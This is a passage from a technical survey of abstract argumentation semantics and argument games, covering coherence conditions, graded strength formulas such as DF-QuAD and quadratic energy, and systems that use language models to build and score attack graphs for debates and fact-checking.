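Some verdicts do stop changing as the limit on replies rises. In Dung's quarrel, speaker A attacks *i1* with *a*, and speaker I can answer with *i1* again or with *i2*, the terrorism charge. If the limit is one reply, A has the last word and *i1* is out. At any higher limit, speaker I can play *i2*, which has no attackers, so *i1* is in.

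The same pattern holds for any finite attack graph if both sides play optimally and the last speaker wins. If the grounded labelling labels the root claim in or out, who has the last permitted turn decides the winner only when the turn limit is below the claim's remoteness. If the claim is undecided, the side with the last permitted turn wins at every limit, because either side can keep replying indefinitely.

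So if two limits that differ by one turn give the same winner, that side also wins under the grounded labelling. A debate organiser could check a verdict by running the same question with limits of, say, six and seven replies. If the winner changed, either the debate was too short or the claim is undecided. Real debaters make mistakes, so the check would need several runs at each limit.

A human judge doesn't have to side with the last speaker. A judge who gives repetition no weight may reach the same verdict after two replies as after three. The verdicts in the table flip because the last-unrefuted-claim rule treats a debater who has run out of time as having no answer.

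### Rules against repetition

Instead of limiting the number of turns, the designers of an argument game can forbid one side to repeat itself. On a finite graph this is enough to end every line of play, and the choice of side determines the semantics. Modgil and Caminada give these rules for the two games:

| Semantics | The opponent may play | The proponent may play |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | any attacker of the last claim | any attacker of the last claim that the proponent has not yet played in this line |
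| Preferred | any attacker of the last claim that the opponent has not yet played in this line | any attacker of the last claim that is compatible with the proponent's earlier claims in this line, including a repeat |

In the grounded game, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the root claim is in the grounded extension. In the preferred game, a winning strategy shows that the root claim is in at least one preferred extension, provided that none of the claims the proponent uses in the strategy attacks itself or another of them. Logicians call membership in at least one preferred extension "credulous" acceptance.

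In the Nixon diamond, suppose the proponent states *q* and the opponent replies with *r*. The proponent's only possible answer is to repeat *q*. The grounded game forbids this, so the proponent loses. The preferred game allows it and then forbids the opponent to repeat *r*, so the proponent wins. A proponent who started with *r* would win the preferred game in the same way. The preferred game therefore lets people successfully defend two contradictory claims, as long as they do so in separate games.

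Modgil and Caminada explain the difference in terms of burden of proof. Under the grounded semantics, a claim must be defended by other arguments, and those by further arguments, until the chain reaches an argument that nothing attacks. A claim may help to defend itself under the preferred semantics.

The compatibility condition has to hold across lines of play as well as within each one. Modgil and Caminada show this with an abstract graph that fits a dispute about reopening a bridge. One objection is that the bridge costs too much. The proponent says tolls will pay for it, the opponent says traffic will fall, and the proponent says traffic will rise. The other objection is that the approach roads will jam. The proponent says they have room to spare, the opponent says traffic will rise, and the proponent says traffic will fall.

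The proponent wins both lines because the opponent may not repeat a prediction, but the whole defence needs traffic to rise and fall at the same time. The root claim is in no preferred extension. A judge who saw only one of the two transcripts could not notice the contradiction. The grounded game doesn't need a separate check for conflicts, because the opponent may use the proponent's own claims against them. Modgil and Caminada proved that a winning strategy in such a game never contains a conflict.

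*Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2020) describes the same distinction without banning repetition. For the grounded semantics, the proponent's strategy must bring every line of play to an end. For the preferred semantics, lines may go on forever, but the two sides must never use the same argument. Speaker I in Dung's quarrel has both kinds of strategy. Answering *a* with *i1* every time keeps the quarrel going without contradiction, while answering with *i2* ends it.

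On an acyclic graph, neither ban changes the winner. Each move goes from a claim to one of its attackers, so nobody can return to a claim they have already used. The compatibility rule doesn't change the winner either. A proponent who can win does so by playing only claims labelled "in", which never attack each other, and the extra restriction can't help a proponent who would lose without it.

Once play is going round a single cycle, forbidding both sides to repeat themselves favours the side that entered the cycle second, because the side that made the first claim in the cycle is the first to need a repeat. The side that enters the cycle first is the proponent in the Nixon diamond and the opponent in the dispute about traffic. In a debate between language models, any such ban would also depend on recognising a reworded claim as an old one, just as merging does.

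### When language models write the attacks

In *Rashomon Memory*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) built a small system in which language models decide which arguments attack which. The system gives an AI agent several separate memories of the same events. In their test, three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept notes on a company's dealings with a client. One focused on the relationship, one on risk and one on finances.

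When a user asks a question, each copy proposes an answer from its own notes. It then sees the other proposals and may attack any that it thinks would mislead the user. A conventional program computes the grounded extension. All the proposals are available before anyone attacks, so there is no order of turns to prevent cycles. Sadowski and Chudziak asked four questions:

| Question | Attacks | Cycles? | Grounded extension |
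|---|---|---|---|
| Was a past discount a good decision? | 0 | no | all three |
| Should the client's subsidiary get similar terms? | 2 | no | risk, finance |
| What is the current risk exposure? | 3 | no | risk |
| How should the company prepare for the client's quarterly review? | 6 | yes | empty |

In the last case, every proposal attacked both of the others. The relationship copy proposed repairing the partnership without dwelling on the discount. The risk copy objected that this would leave breaches of company policy unaddressed, and the relationship copy replied that a review about compliance could alienate the client. The financial copy argued that restoring the profit margin should take priority over both.

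Every argument in this graph is attacked, so the grounded extension is empty. Each of the three preferred extensions contains a single proposal, and each is also stable because every proposal attacks the other two. The system shows the user all three proposals and explains that they conflict. This is sensible for an adviser, since the right preparation depends on what the company wants, but it would not give a debate judge the winner they have to name.

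We could force a result by making the three copies speak in turn and letting each attack only earlier proposals. This would remove three of the six attacks and make the graph acyclic. All the semantics would then accept the last speaker's proposal and reject the other two, so the speaking order would decide the winner.

Sadowski and Chudziak present the system as a demonstration and don't claim that it beats simpler methods. They told the models to attack only when they had a genuine reason, and three of the four graphs suggest that the models followed this instruction. But the design doesn't guarantee this, and Sadowski and Chudziak call it the main open question. If the models attacked every argument, the grounded extension would always be empty.

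### How common cycles are

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often cycles occur in attack graphs drawn from human or AI debates. One of the four graphs in *Rashomon Memory* was cyclic, but four graphs are far too few to estimate a rate, and all four questions concerned the same client.

The closest data for human debates come from NoDE, a benchmark that *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses to test language models. People labelled pairs of arguments from the website DebatePedia and the jury drama *Twelve Angry Men* as supporting or attacking each other, and built graphs from the pairs. All the graphs in the study are acyclic. This is weak evidence that human debates lack cycles, because the result could come from how people chose and labelled the pairs rather than from the debates themselves. Kialo's reply trees are no better as evidence, since a tree can't contain a cycle whatever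 people write in it.

A count of cyclic graphs would mostly reflect the rules for drawing them unless annotators drew each graph at least twice from the same transcript, once allowing attacks only on earlier statements and once judging every pair of statements in both directions. They would also have to report how often they merged repeated claims.

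## How many cycles a verdict can tolerate

A cycle in an attack graph does not always affect the verdict. In Dung's quarrel, the opening complaint *i1* and the reply *a* attack each other. But the terrorism charge *i2* also attacks *a*, and nothing attacks *i2*, so all four semantics reject *a* and accept {*i1*, *i2*}.

The number of cycles matters little. If speaker I had a hundred complaints, each in a mutual attack with *a*, the graph would have at least a hundred cycles, and *i2* would still settle them all by putting *a* out. Cycles of odd length can be settled the same way. The three inspectors' reports criticise one another in a circle, with A attacking B, B attacking C and C attacking A. If someone shows that A's instruments were faulty and nobody can answer, A is out, so B is in and C is out.

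Baroni and colleagues describe a procedure that identifies exactly the graphs on which all four semantics agree. It sorts a finite graph into groups of mutually reachable arguments, as CF2 semantics does.

1. Find every group that no argument outside it attacks.
2. If any of these groups has more than one member, or consists of an argument that attacks itself, stop. The semantics disagree.
3. Otherwise, delete these arguments and everything they attack, then start again with what is left.

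If the procedure deletes the whole graph, the semantics agree. In the quarrel, it first deletes *i2* and *a*, then *i1*. In the Nixon diamond, the procedure stops immediately because the only group has two members.

### A test for the root claim

A debate needs a verdict only on its root claim, so it doesn't matter if the semantics disagree about other arguments. We can test the root claim by computing the grounded labelling. If the root is labelled in, every complete, preferred and stable extension accepts it, and if it is labelled out, they all reject it.

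The proof uses the fact that the grounded extension G is a subset of every complete extension. Let C be any complete extension, which may also be preferred or stable.

1. If the root is in, it belongs to G and therefore to C.
2. If the root is out, some member of G attacks it. That member also belongs to C. Since C has no internal attacks, it can't contain the root.

The test is exact for complete extensions, because if the root is undecided, G itself is a complete extension that neither contains the root nor attacks it. It is only sufficient for preferred extensions, which may all accept a root that the grounded labelling leaves undecided.

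The same proof covers semi-stable, ideal and eager semantics, since their extensions are complete too. It doesn't cover stage semantics, which can accept an argument even when nothing attacks its attacker.

The test takes linear time because the labelling procedure needs to look at each attack only once. It can also ignore every argument that has no path of attacks to the root. This doesn't change the root's label, because a grounded label depends only on the attackers' labels, and if an argument has a path to the root, so do all its attackers. If the two sides in the bridge debate also argue in circles about the mayor's honesty, and none of those arguments bears on the bridge, the judge can skip them.

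An argument can have a path to the root without affecting the verdict. In the bridge debate, the laboratory's report F has a path to R through D and B. But E already puts B out, so R stays in even if we delete F.

When the root is undecided, the labelling also helps to find the reason. Every undecided argument has an undecided attacker, so tracing these attackers back from the root of a finite graph leads to a cycle of undecided arguments. An organiser could then ask the debaters for more evidence on that cycle. In the engineers' dispute, an unanswered objection to the calculation that the beam will crack puts R in, and one to the calculation that it will hold puts R out.

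### Graphs on which the root's status varies

In the graphs below, R is the root claim. An arrow means "attacks", and a double arrow means the attack is mutual.

| Attacks | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* → *s*, nothing attacks R | in | in the only extension | no extension |
| R ↔ *a* | undecided | in one of two | in one of two |
| *a* ↔ *b*, *a* → *c*, *b* → *c*, *c* → R | undecided | in both | in both |
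| R ↔ *a*, R → *c*, *c* → *a* | undecided | in the only extension | in the only extension |
| *a* ↔ *b*, *b* → *c*, *c* → R, R → *e*, *e* → *c* | undecided | in one of two | in the only extension |

In the first graph, *s* has no connection to R, yet it prevents any stable extension from existing. Young adopts the convention that no argument is then justified under stable semantics, so R fails. A losing debater could therefore spoil a verdict under stable semantics by stating an irrelevant paradox.

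According to *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014), some authors consider only graphs without odd cycles, because they think such cycles carry counterintuitive information. A self-attack is a cycle of length one, so this restriction would exclude *s*.

The second graph is the Nixon diamond again, with R as one of two bare rivals, and no semantics produces a winner.

The third graph, on which the grounded and preferred semantics disagreed earlier, is harder to judge. Suppose *c* is the claim that nobody inspected the bridge last year, which would be a reason to keep lorries off it. One witness says that only Mrs Hall inspected it, and another says that only Mr Reed did. The witnesses contradict each other, but both contradict *c*, so R belongs to every preferred extension.

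This seems right if one of the witnesses must be telling the truth. But the contradiction may also mean that neither is reliable, in which case nobody has answered *c*. The graph is the same in both cases, so the choice between the grounded and preferred verdicts depends on information that isn't in the graph.

In the fourth graph, R is the only argument that can be defended, since *a* cannot be defended against *c*, and *c* cannot be defended against R. The grounded semantics still gives no verdict, because R's only defence against *a* is its own counterattack.

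Baroni and colleagues use the last graph to separate preferred from stable semantics. The dispute between *a* and *b* can be settled by accepting either one. Accepting *b* puts *c* and *e* out and R in. Accepting *a* puts *b* out and leaves *c*, R and *e* undecided in a cycle of three. Both choices give preferred extensions, but only accepting *b* gives a stable one. R is therefore accepted under stable semantics, but a cautious user of preferred semantics does not accept it.

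### Conditions on the whole graph

Dung also looked for conditions under which the preferred and stable semantics agree, even if there are several extensions. He calls a graph coherent if every preferred extension is stable. Every graph has a preferred extension, so a coherent graph always has a stable one.

His conditions depend on whether paths of attacks have odd or even length. An argument indirectly attacks another if some path from it to the other has odd length, and indirectly defends it if some path has even length. An argument that does both is controversial with respect to the other. Zero counts as an even length, so every argument indirectly defends itself. An argument on an odd cycle also indirectly attacks itself, so it is controversial with respect to itself.

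| Condition | Definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded | no endless sequence in which each argument is attacked by the next | all four semantics agree on one extension |
| Uncontroversial | no argument is controversial with respect to any argument | the graph is coherent, and the grounded extension contains exactly what all preferred extensions share |
| Limited controversial | no endless sequence in which each argument after the first is controversial with respect to the one before | the graph is coherent |
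| Coherent | every preferred extension is stable | at least one stable extension exists |

Each of the first two conditions implies the third, and the third implies the fourth. The first two don't imply each other. The Nixon diamond is uncontroversial but not well-founded. The version of the bridge debate in which F attacks both A and D is well-founded but controversial, because F reaches R in two attacks through A and in three through D and B.

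Young shows that a finite graph is limited controversial exactly when it has no odd cycles. A graph with odd cycles can still be coherent. For example, the inspectors' reports form an odd cycle, but adding an unanswered objection to report A makes the graph coherent.

Dung's Theorem 33 states that limited controversial graphs are coherent and that uncontroversial graphs also have the property in the table's second row. To prove the first part, suppose that a limited controversial graph has a preferred extension E that is not stable. Then some arguments, the leftovers, are neither in E nor attacked by E. Consider only the attacks among the leftovers.

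1. If some leftover has no attacker among the leftovers, it forms an admissible set there by itself.
2. Otherwise, choose a leftover *x* with respect to which no leftover is controversial. There must be one, or we could build an endless sequence of controversial arguments. Collect all the leftovers that indirectly defend *x*, including *x* itself.
3. No collected argument attacks another. If *y* attacked *z*, then *y* would indirectly attack *x* through *z* as well as defending it, and so would be controversial with respect to *x*.
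4. The collected set defends itself. Any leftover that attacks a member has an attacker of its own, which is two attacks further back from *x* than the member and so belongs to the set.
5. In either case, we can add the new set to E. E attacks none of the leftovers, and no leftover attacks E, because E would have to attack it back. The result is a larger admissible set, which is impossible because E is preferred.

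The proof of the second part starts from the grounded extension instead of E, so the leftover arguments are the undecided ones. In an uncontroversial graph, step 2 works for any undecided argument *x*, so some preferred extension contains *x*. Every undecided argument has an undecided attacker, and step 2 works for the attacker of *x* too, so another preferred extension contains that attacker and rejects *x*. Therefore no undecided argument belongs to every preferred extension.

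This makes the root test exact for the preferred semantics on uncontroversial graphs, so if the root is undecided, the preferred extensions disagree about it. The result does not apply to the graph with the two witnesses, because *a* reaches R by two attacks through *c* and by three through *b* and *c*, which makes *a* controversial with respect to R.

Baroni and colleagues describe another class of coherent graphs, in which no argument attacks itself and every attack within a cycle is mutual. These graphs can contain odd cycles. A graph has this form when debaters attack only each other's conclusions and every one-way attack reflects a consistent ranking of the arguments by strength. The judge with circular preferences among Alaska, Bali and Hawaii has no such ranking, and the resulting cycle of three has no stable extension.

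### How hard it is to check for agreement

Checking coherence directly can be very slow. The problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete for finite graphs, a result that Yan Zhang and Kehan Liu, in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*, credit to Dunne and Bench-Capon's 2002 paper *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems*.

The class Π₂ᵖ contains yes-or-no questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y that passes a quick check?", where X and Y are not much longer than the question itself. Coherence fits this form. We can picture it as a two-statement debate in which the first speaker names an admissible set that is not stable and the second tries to extend it to a larger admissible set. The graph is coherent exactly when the second speaker can always do this.

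"Complete" means that every question in the class can be translated efficiently into a question about coherence, so a fast method for coherence would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, because it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes in which each level adds another "for every" or "there is". Checking every set of arguments is impractical even for modest graphs, since 100 arguments form about 10³⁰ sets.

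Zhang and Liu therefore look for conditions that guarantee coherence and are easier to check. They choose a collection of paths and say that one argument precedes another if the collection contains a path from the first to the second, and also a path to the second from some argument that the first attacks. If the collection contains all even paths, "precedes" means the same as Dung's "is controversial with respect to", because the extra attack turns an even path into an odd one.

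Other collections give weaker requirements. Zhang and Liu, for example, use paths made only of one-way attacks and set a minimum length for them. They proved that the graph is coherent if no argument attacks itself and the chosen relation has no endless descending sequence. Varying the minimum length gives only three distinct conditions. A second family, which also compares the attackers that arguments have in common, gives infinitely many.

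One consequence is that a finite graph without self-attacks is coherent if every cycle includes at least one mutual attack. This covers the fourth graph in the table of examples, where R and *a* attack each other, R attacks *c*, and *c* attacks *a*. Dung's condition doesn't cover that graph because R, *c* and *a* form an odd cycle, but Zhang and Liu's does because *a* and R attack each other.

They also show that the search can start with the grounded labelling. If the preferred and stable semantics agree on the part of the graph that this labelling leaves undecided, they agree on the whole graph. The linear-time procedure may therefore remove most of the graph before the hard problem has to be solved, and in Dung's quarrel it removes all of it.

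A debate designer doesn't need to solve the hard problem of deciding coherence, because coherence doesn't determine whether there is a clear verdict. The Nixon diamond is coherent but has no winner, while a graph with an irrelevant self-attacking argument is not coherent, yet R can still win under the grounded, complete and preferred semantics. The designer needs the root's label and a rule, announced in advance, for a root that stays undecided. The rule might give the proponent the burden of proof, so that an undecided root loses, or allow more time for arguments about the cycle that left it undecided.

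## Graded argument strengths and the systems that use them

Many systems that connect language models to attack graphs give every claim a number between 0 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance), instead of labeling it "in" or "out". A claim starts with a base strength, such as a model's estimate of how convincing it is on its own. A formula, which specialists call a graded (or gradual) semantics, then lowers this number for attackers and raises it for supporters to produce a final strength. To reach a verdict, a system usually accepts the root claim if its final strength is above 0.5.

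Dung's theorem is about extensions, so it doesn't cover graded semantics, which assign strengths to arguments instead. On a finite acyclic graph, each graded semantics still gives every argument exactly one strength, but two of them can give the same argument different strengths.

### One answer for each formula

Most graded semantics work in two steps. The first combines the final strengths of a claim's attackers and supporters into one number, and the second uses that number to adjust the claim's base strength. Potyka (2018) proved in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* that, under mild conditions, each semantics of this kind gives exactly one answer on a finite acyclic graph.

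The proof works like labelling a graph level by level, with numbers instead of labels. Claims without attackers or supporters keep their base strengths, and every later claim depends only on strengths that are already final, so one pass is enough.

Dung's four semantics agree on acyclic graphs because all their extensions pass Caminada's test, and only one labelling of such a graph passes it. Graded semantics have no common test, because each has its own equation, and different equations generally have different solutions.

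On graphs with cycles, a formula may not produce stable strengths. The usual method is to start from the base strengths and repeatedly recalculate every argument's strength. Suppose the two arguments of the Nixon diamond have base strength 1, and each one's new strength is 1 minus the other's current strength. Both drop to 0, then return to 1, and keep alternating.

### Two formulas that can disagree

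Two of the most popular formulas are DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed DF-QuAD to help people choose between options in ill-defined decision problems. Write β(*a*) for the base strength of *a* and *s*(*a*) for its final strength. If *b* is the only attacker of *a* and *a* has no supporters, the formulas are:

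- DF-QuAD: *s*(*a*) = β(*a*)(1 − *s*(*b*))
- Quadratic energy: *s*(*a*) = β(*a*)(1 − *h*(*s*(*b*))), where *h*(*z*) = *z*²/(1 + *z*²)

With several attackers, DF-QuAD multiplies β(*a*) by 1 − *s*(*b*) for each of them, while quadratic energy adds up their strengths before applying *h*.

In a chain where *c* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *a*, with all three given a base strength of 0.5, *c* stays at 0.5 because nothing attacks it. Under DF-QuAD, *b* gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and *a* gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Under quadratic energy, *b* gets 0.4 because *h*(0.5) is 0.2, and *a* gets about 0.43 because *h*(0.4) is about 0.14. Both formulas therefore reject *a*, which the grounded semantics accepts.

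This happens because an attack can only lower the strength of the claim it targets. Without *c*, *a* would get 0.25 under DF-QuAD and 0.4 under quadratic energy, so *c* helps *a*, but it can never raise *a* above its base strength. If every base strength is 0.5 and the graph contains only attacks, both formulas put every attacked claim below 0.5, however well its defenders answer the attacks. A system that starts from neutral base strengths therefore needs supporters, or a lower acceptance threshold, to accept any disputed claim.

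In the second case, the root claim has base strength 1 and one unrefuted attacker of strength 0.9. DF-QuAD gives the root 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. Quadratic energy gives it about 0.55, because *h*(0.9) is about 0.45. DF-QuAD rejects the root, as the grounded semantics does, but quadratic energy accepts it. Under quadratic energy, a single attacker can remove at most half of a claim's base strength.

If every base strength is 1, DF-QuAD is the product formula that Gabbay and Rodrigues discuss, so it reproduces the grounded labelling on any finite acyclic attack graph. Quadratic energy doesn't, even with those base strengths. Suppose a claim faces three objections, each refuted by an unanswered reply. Under quadratic energy each objection keeps a strength of 0.5, and their total of 1.5 reduces the claim to about 0.31, while DF-QuAD leaves the claim at 1. Quadratic energy can therefore be harsher than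 DF-QuAD as well as more lenient, and an opponent can win under it by raising many objections, even if all of them are refuted.

On a graph with a cycle, quadratic energy can also accept two contradictory claims. In the Nixon diamond with base strengths of 1, repeated recalculation brings both arguments to about 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, quadratic energy then accepts both the claim that Nixon was a pacifist and the claim that he wasn't, which no extension allows.

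### How far the formulas can differ

Two other formulas differ even more from DF-QuAD. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) compares four formulas on small acyclic graphs. In one example, a claim about AI and employment has base strength 0.5, one attacker of strength 0.9, and two supporters of strengths 0.1 and 0.2. In another, a claim of base strength 1 has one attacker of strength 1.

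| Formula | Employment claim | Claim of strength 1 with an attacker of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.19 | 0 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Euler-based | 0.41 | 1 |
| MLP-based | 0.35 | 1 |

(The paper gives 0.62 for the employment claim under the MLP-based formula, but the formula as printed there yields 0.35.)

In the second example, the final strength ranges from complete rejection to complete acceptance on a graph with just two claims. The MLP-based formula, named after a simple type of neural network, never changes the strength of a claim that starts at exactly 1. The Euler-based formula never reduces a claim's strength below the square of its base strength, so a claim that starts above about 0.71 stays above 0.5 whatever anyone says against it. This seems unacceptable in a debate, where the opponent should always have some chance of winning.

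Alfano and colleagues also object to DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. Under DF-QuAD, one supporter of strength 1 cancels any number of attackers of strength 1. Under quadratic energy, only the difference between the total strength of the attackers and that of the supporters matters, so two attackers and no supporters have the same effect as 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters, all of strength 1. Alfano and colleagues therefore propose two more formulas, each in two versions.

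No formula seems right in every case. DF-QuAD is closest to Dung's semantics because one fully accepted attacker is enough to defeat a claim, but further attacks on that claim then have no effect. According to *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), quadratic energy satisfies strict monotonicity, which DF-QuAD does not. Roughly, this means that adding an argument with some strength always changes the result a little. That is useful if a person wants to see the effect of every correction, but less useful if a debater can benefit from making many weak objections.

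### ArgLLM

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built one of the first systems to combine language models with a graded semantics. Their system, ArgLLM, decides whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In the deeper version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments, which makes seven claims including the root.
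2. The model rates how convincing each argument is, and these ratings become the base strengths. The root starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate.
3. DF-QuAD computes the root's final strength. The system answers "true" if it is above 0.5.

When a graph has supporters as well as attackers, DF-QuAD combines the attackers' strengths into one number and the supporters' strengths into another, then moves the claim's strength towards the stronger side in proportion to the difference. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model rated the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so the answer is "true".

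Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM, using models that are now long out of date, on three sets of 500 claims covering general knowledge, multi-step reasoning and medicine. It was about as accurate as asking the model directly or having it reason step by step first. With GPT-4o, the largest model tested, both simpler methods reached 85% on the medical claims, while the four versions of ArgLLM scored between 74% and 83%.

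The choice of formula made little difference. With one argument on each side and a neutral root, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy always give the same verdict, because both accept the claim exactly when the supporter is stronger than the attacker. In the other versions, their accuracies never differed by more than five percentage points. These small, balanced trees are a weak test because they leave out most situations where the formulas conflict.

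ArgLLM's main advantage is that people can dispute its answers. In one example, the model wrongly called a claim false because it rated a fallacious counterargument at 0.9. When a user lowered the rating to 0.5, the answer changed to "true". Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the base strength of an argument on the claim's side, or lowering that of an argument on the opposing side, never weakens the claim. A model that answers directly has no such guarantee.

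### Building graphs that can't contain cycles

ArgLLM's graphs are trees, so it doesn't need to check them for cycles. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) and *ARGORA* (2026) each describe a later system that also arranges arguments in trees.

A system that extracts arguments from an existing text can instead use the order in which they were spoken. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge whether each argument in a debate attacks or supports each earlier one, but never whether an earlier argument attacks or supports a later one.

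*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses different methods for two tasks. Its system for debates, Qnt-Arg, builds arguments in levels. Each argument below the root targets exactly one argument in the level above, so following the arrows always leads up towards the root.

The fact-checking system Qlt-Arg treats each piece of evidence as an argument and gives it a credibility score. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. If their scores are equal, neither attacks the other. The attack graph therefore has no cycles, because credibility would have to fall at every step around a cycle and still return to its starting value.

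Qlt-Arg's treatment of ties is questionable. Suppose the two engineers who disagree about the bridge's main beam are equally credible. Neither calculation then attacks the other, so the system can accept both instead of leaving them undecided. This keeps the graph acyclic but hides the conflict.

Qlt-Arg computes the grounded extension of its graph. By Dung's theorem, the complete, preferred and stable semantics would accept the same evidence. The theorem doesn't cover Qnt-Arg, which uses a version of DF-QuAD.

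### Predicting who won a debate

Qnt-Arg starts from the transcript of a real debate and a proposed outcome, such as "the petitioner wins". For each speaker, a language model writes an argument for or against the outcome from that speaker's perspective. To build a second level, the model writes two more arguments per speaker, one supporting and one attacking an argument in the first level. With four speakers, the graph has five claims after one level, counting the outcome, and 13 after two.

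The system then scores each argument twice, once for whether it is valid and once for whether it bears on its target. The first score becomes the argument's base strength, and the second determines how much of that strength reaches the target. The root's base strength comes from a separate "decision model", which reads the transcript and returns a score for a given answer without writing any text.

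Han and colleagues tested the system on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates. They removed winner announcements and vote counts from the transcripts. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and those for ArgLLM and Qnt-Arg use two levels of arguments.

| Collection | What the recorded answer says | Language model alone | Decision model alone | ArgLLM | Qnt-Arg |
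|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMV | whether a line of replies changed the original poster's view | 68.47 | 70.28 | 61.24 | 70.88 |
| DebateArt | whether the "pro" side won | 70.21 | 77.66 | 63.83 | 76.60 |
| CEDAR | whether the affirmative side won | 58.28 | 66.46 | 51.74 | 67.89 |
| IQ2 | whether the side for the motion gained more audience support | 59.05 | 60.00 | 48.57 | 60.00 |
| Supreme Court | whether the petitioner won | 77.00 | 76.60 | 65.20 | 81.00 |
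| Wikipedia deletion debates | whether editors chose a given outcome, such as "keep" or "delete" | 97.40 | 97.80 | 83.60 | 97.80 |
| All six | | 74.38 | 76.99 | 64.64 | 78.41 |

In every collection the target is the recorded outcome, which need not be the truth.

Qnt-Arg beats direct answering by about four percentage points, but most of this gain comes from the decision model, which reaches 76.99% accuracy without any arguments. The argument graph adds 1.42 points, or 31 more correct answers out of 2,186. When Han and colleagues replaced the decision model's score with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.75%, about the same as direct answering. When they also merged the two scores for each argument into one, accuracy fell to 72.37%, which is worse than direct answering.

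This last version is the fairest comparison with ArgLLM, which also had a neutral root and a single score per argument. The remaining gap of almost eight points probably comes mostly from basing the arguments on what the speakers said. ArgLLM writes its own arguments for and against the outcome, and even a good argument does little to predict who won in court if nobody made it there.

Adding a second level of arguments raised accuracy only from 78.32% to 78.41%, or two more correct answers in total. ArgLLM did slightly worse with a second level, falling from 65.69% to 64.64%. Replies to objections distinguish an attack graph from a list of pros and cons, so these results only weakly support the idea that the graph's structure matters in predicting these outcomes.

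The second level did change some individual verdicts. In a debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave the side for the motion a score of 0.385. The first-level arguments and most of the second-level ones raised this to 0.492. Two more second-level replies, which weakened objections to the proposed outcome, raised it to 0.526, just enough to make the verdict correct. Small changes like this help most when the decision model has low confidence. When its confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33 new ones.

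Han and colleagues also had a language model decide from the arguments. It reached 73.92% from the text alone and 75.07% when it also saw the graph and all the scores. With grounded labels and credibility scores, as in Qlt-Arg, it reached 75.39%. These results don't show that DF-QuAD is better than the grounded semantics for debates, because a language model made the final decision in the grounded version but not in Qnt-Arg.

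### Checking facts with grounded labels

For fact-checking, Qlt-Arg collects several pieces of evidence and computes which of them belong to the grounded extension. A language model then receives all the evidence, the credibility scores and the list of accepted items, and gives the final answer.

One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the body of the same report said that vomiting had caused a tear. Given only the evidence, the language model answered yes. Qlt-Arg rated the body at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the body attacked the headline and the grounded semantics rejected it. The same model then correctly answered no.

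Han and colleagues ran the system on three collections of questions. These are the percentages of correct answers with up to ten pieces of evidence:

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without evidence | 78.56 | 68.00 | 84.00 |
| Language model with evidence | 78.23 | 78.00 | 83.00 |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.33 | 77.89 | 82.00 |
| Qlt-Arg only if it rejects some evidence | 78.40 | 80.50 | 84.00 |
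| ArgRAG | 68.69 | 62.31 | 79.50 |

ArgRAG, an earlier system, applies quadratic energy semantics to the evidence and gives every argument a starting strength of 0.5. It did worse than the language model alone on all three collections.

For most questions, the labels didn't distinguish between pieces of evidence because the grounded extension contained all of them. This happened for 73% of CONFACT questions, 82% of AVeriTeC questions and 94% of DeepFact-Bench questions. Han and colleagues therefore tried using the labels only when the extension left something out. With either ten or five pieces of evidence, that version beat the language model with evidence on all three collections, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. They devised it after analysing results on the same collections, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

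The labels also didn't help on their own. On CONFACT, the language model scored 78.23% with neither labels nor credibility scores, 76.72% with labels alone, 78.52% with credibility scores alone, and 80.33% with both. This may be because a list of accepted evidence doesn't show why the rest was rejected, whereas the credibility scores show how close each conflict was.

### How well language models reproduce a graded semantics

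The systems above use a program to compute strengths. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tests whether language models reach similar results from the text of a debate alone. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues gave models the arguments in their original order, without saying which attacked or supported which, and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. They compared these rankings with those that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, produced from graphs people had drawn.

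The test material was the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 debates from DebatePedia, averaging 13 arguments each. Every argument targets at most one other, so none answers two objections, as the laboratory report does in the bridge debate. All base strengths were 0.5.

QuAD treats a claim with only attackers, or only supporters, as DF-QuAD does. If a claim has both, QuAD computes one result from the attackers and another from the supporters, then averages them. This can cause sudden jumps. A claim of base strength 0.5 with one supporter of strength 0.5 gets 0.75, but adding an attacker of strength 0, which should make no difference, lowers it to 0.625. DF-QuAD removes such jumps, hence the "discontinuity-free" in its name.

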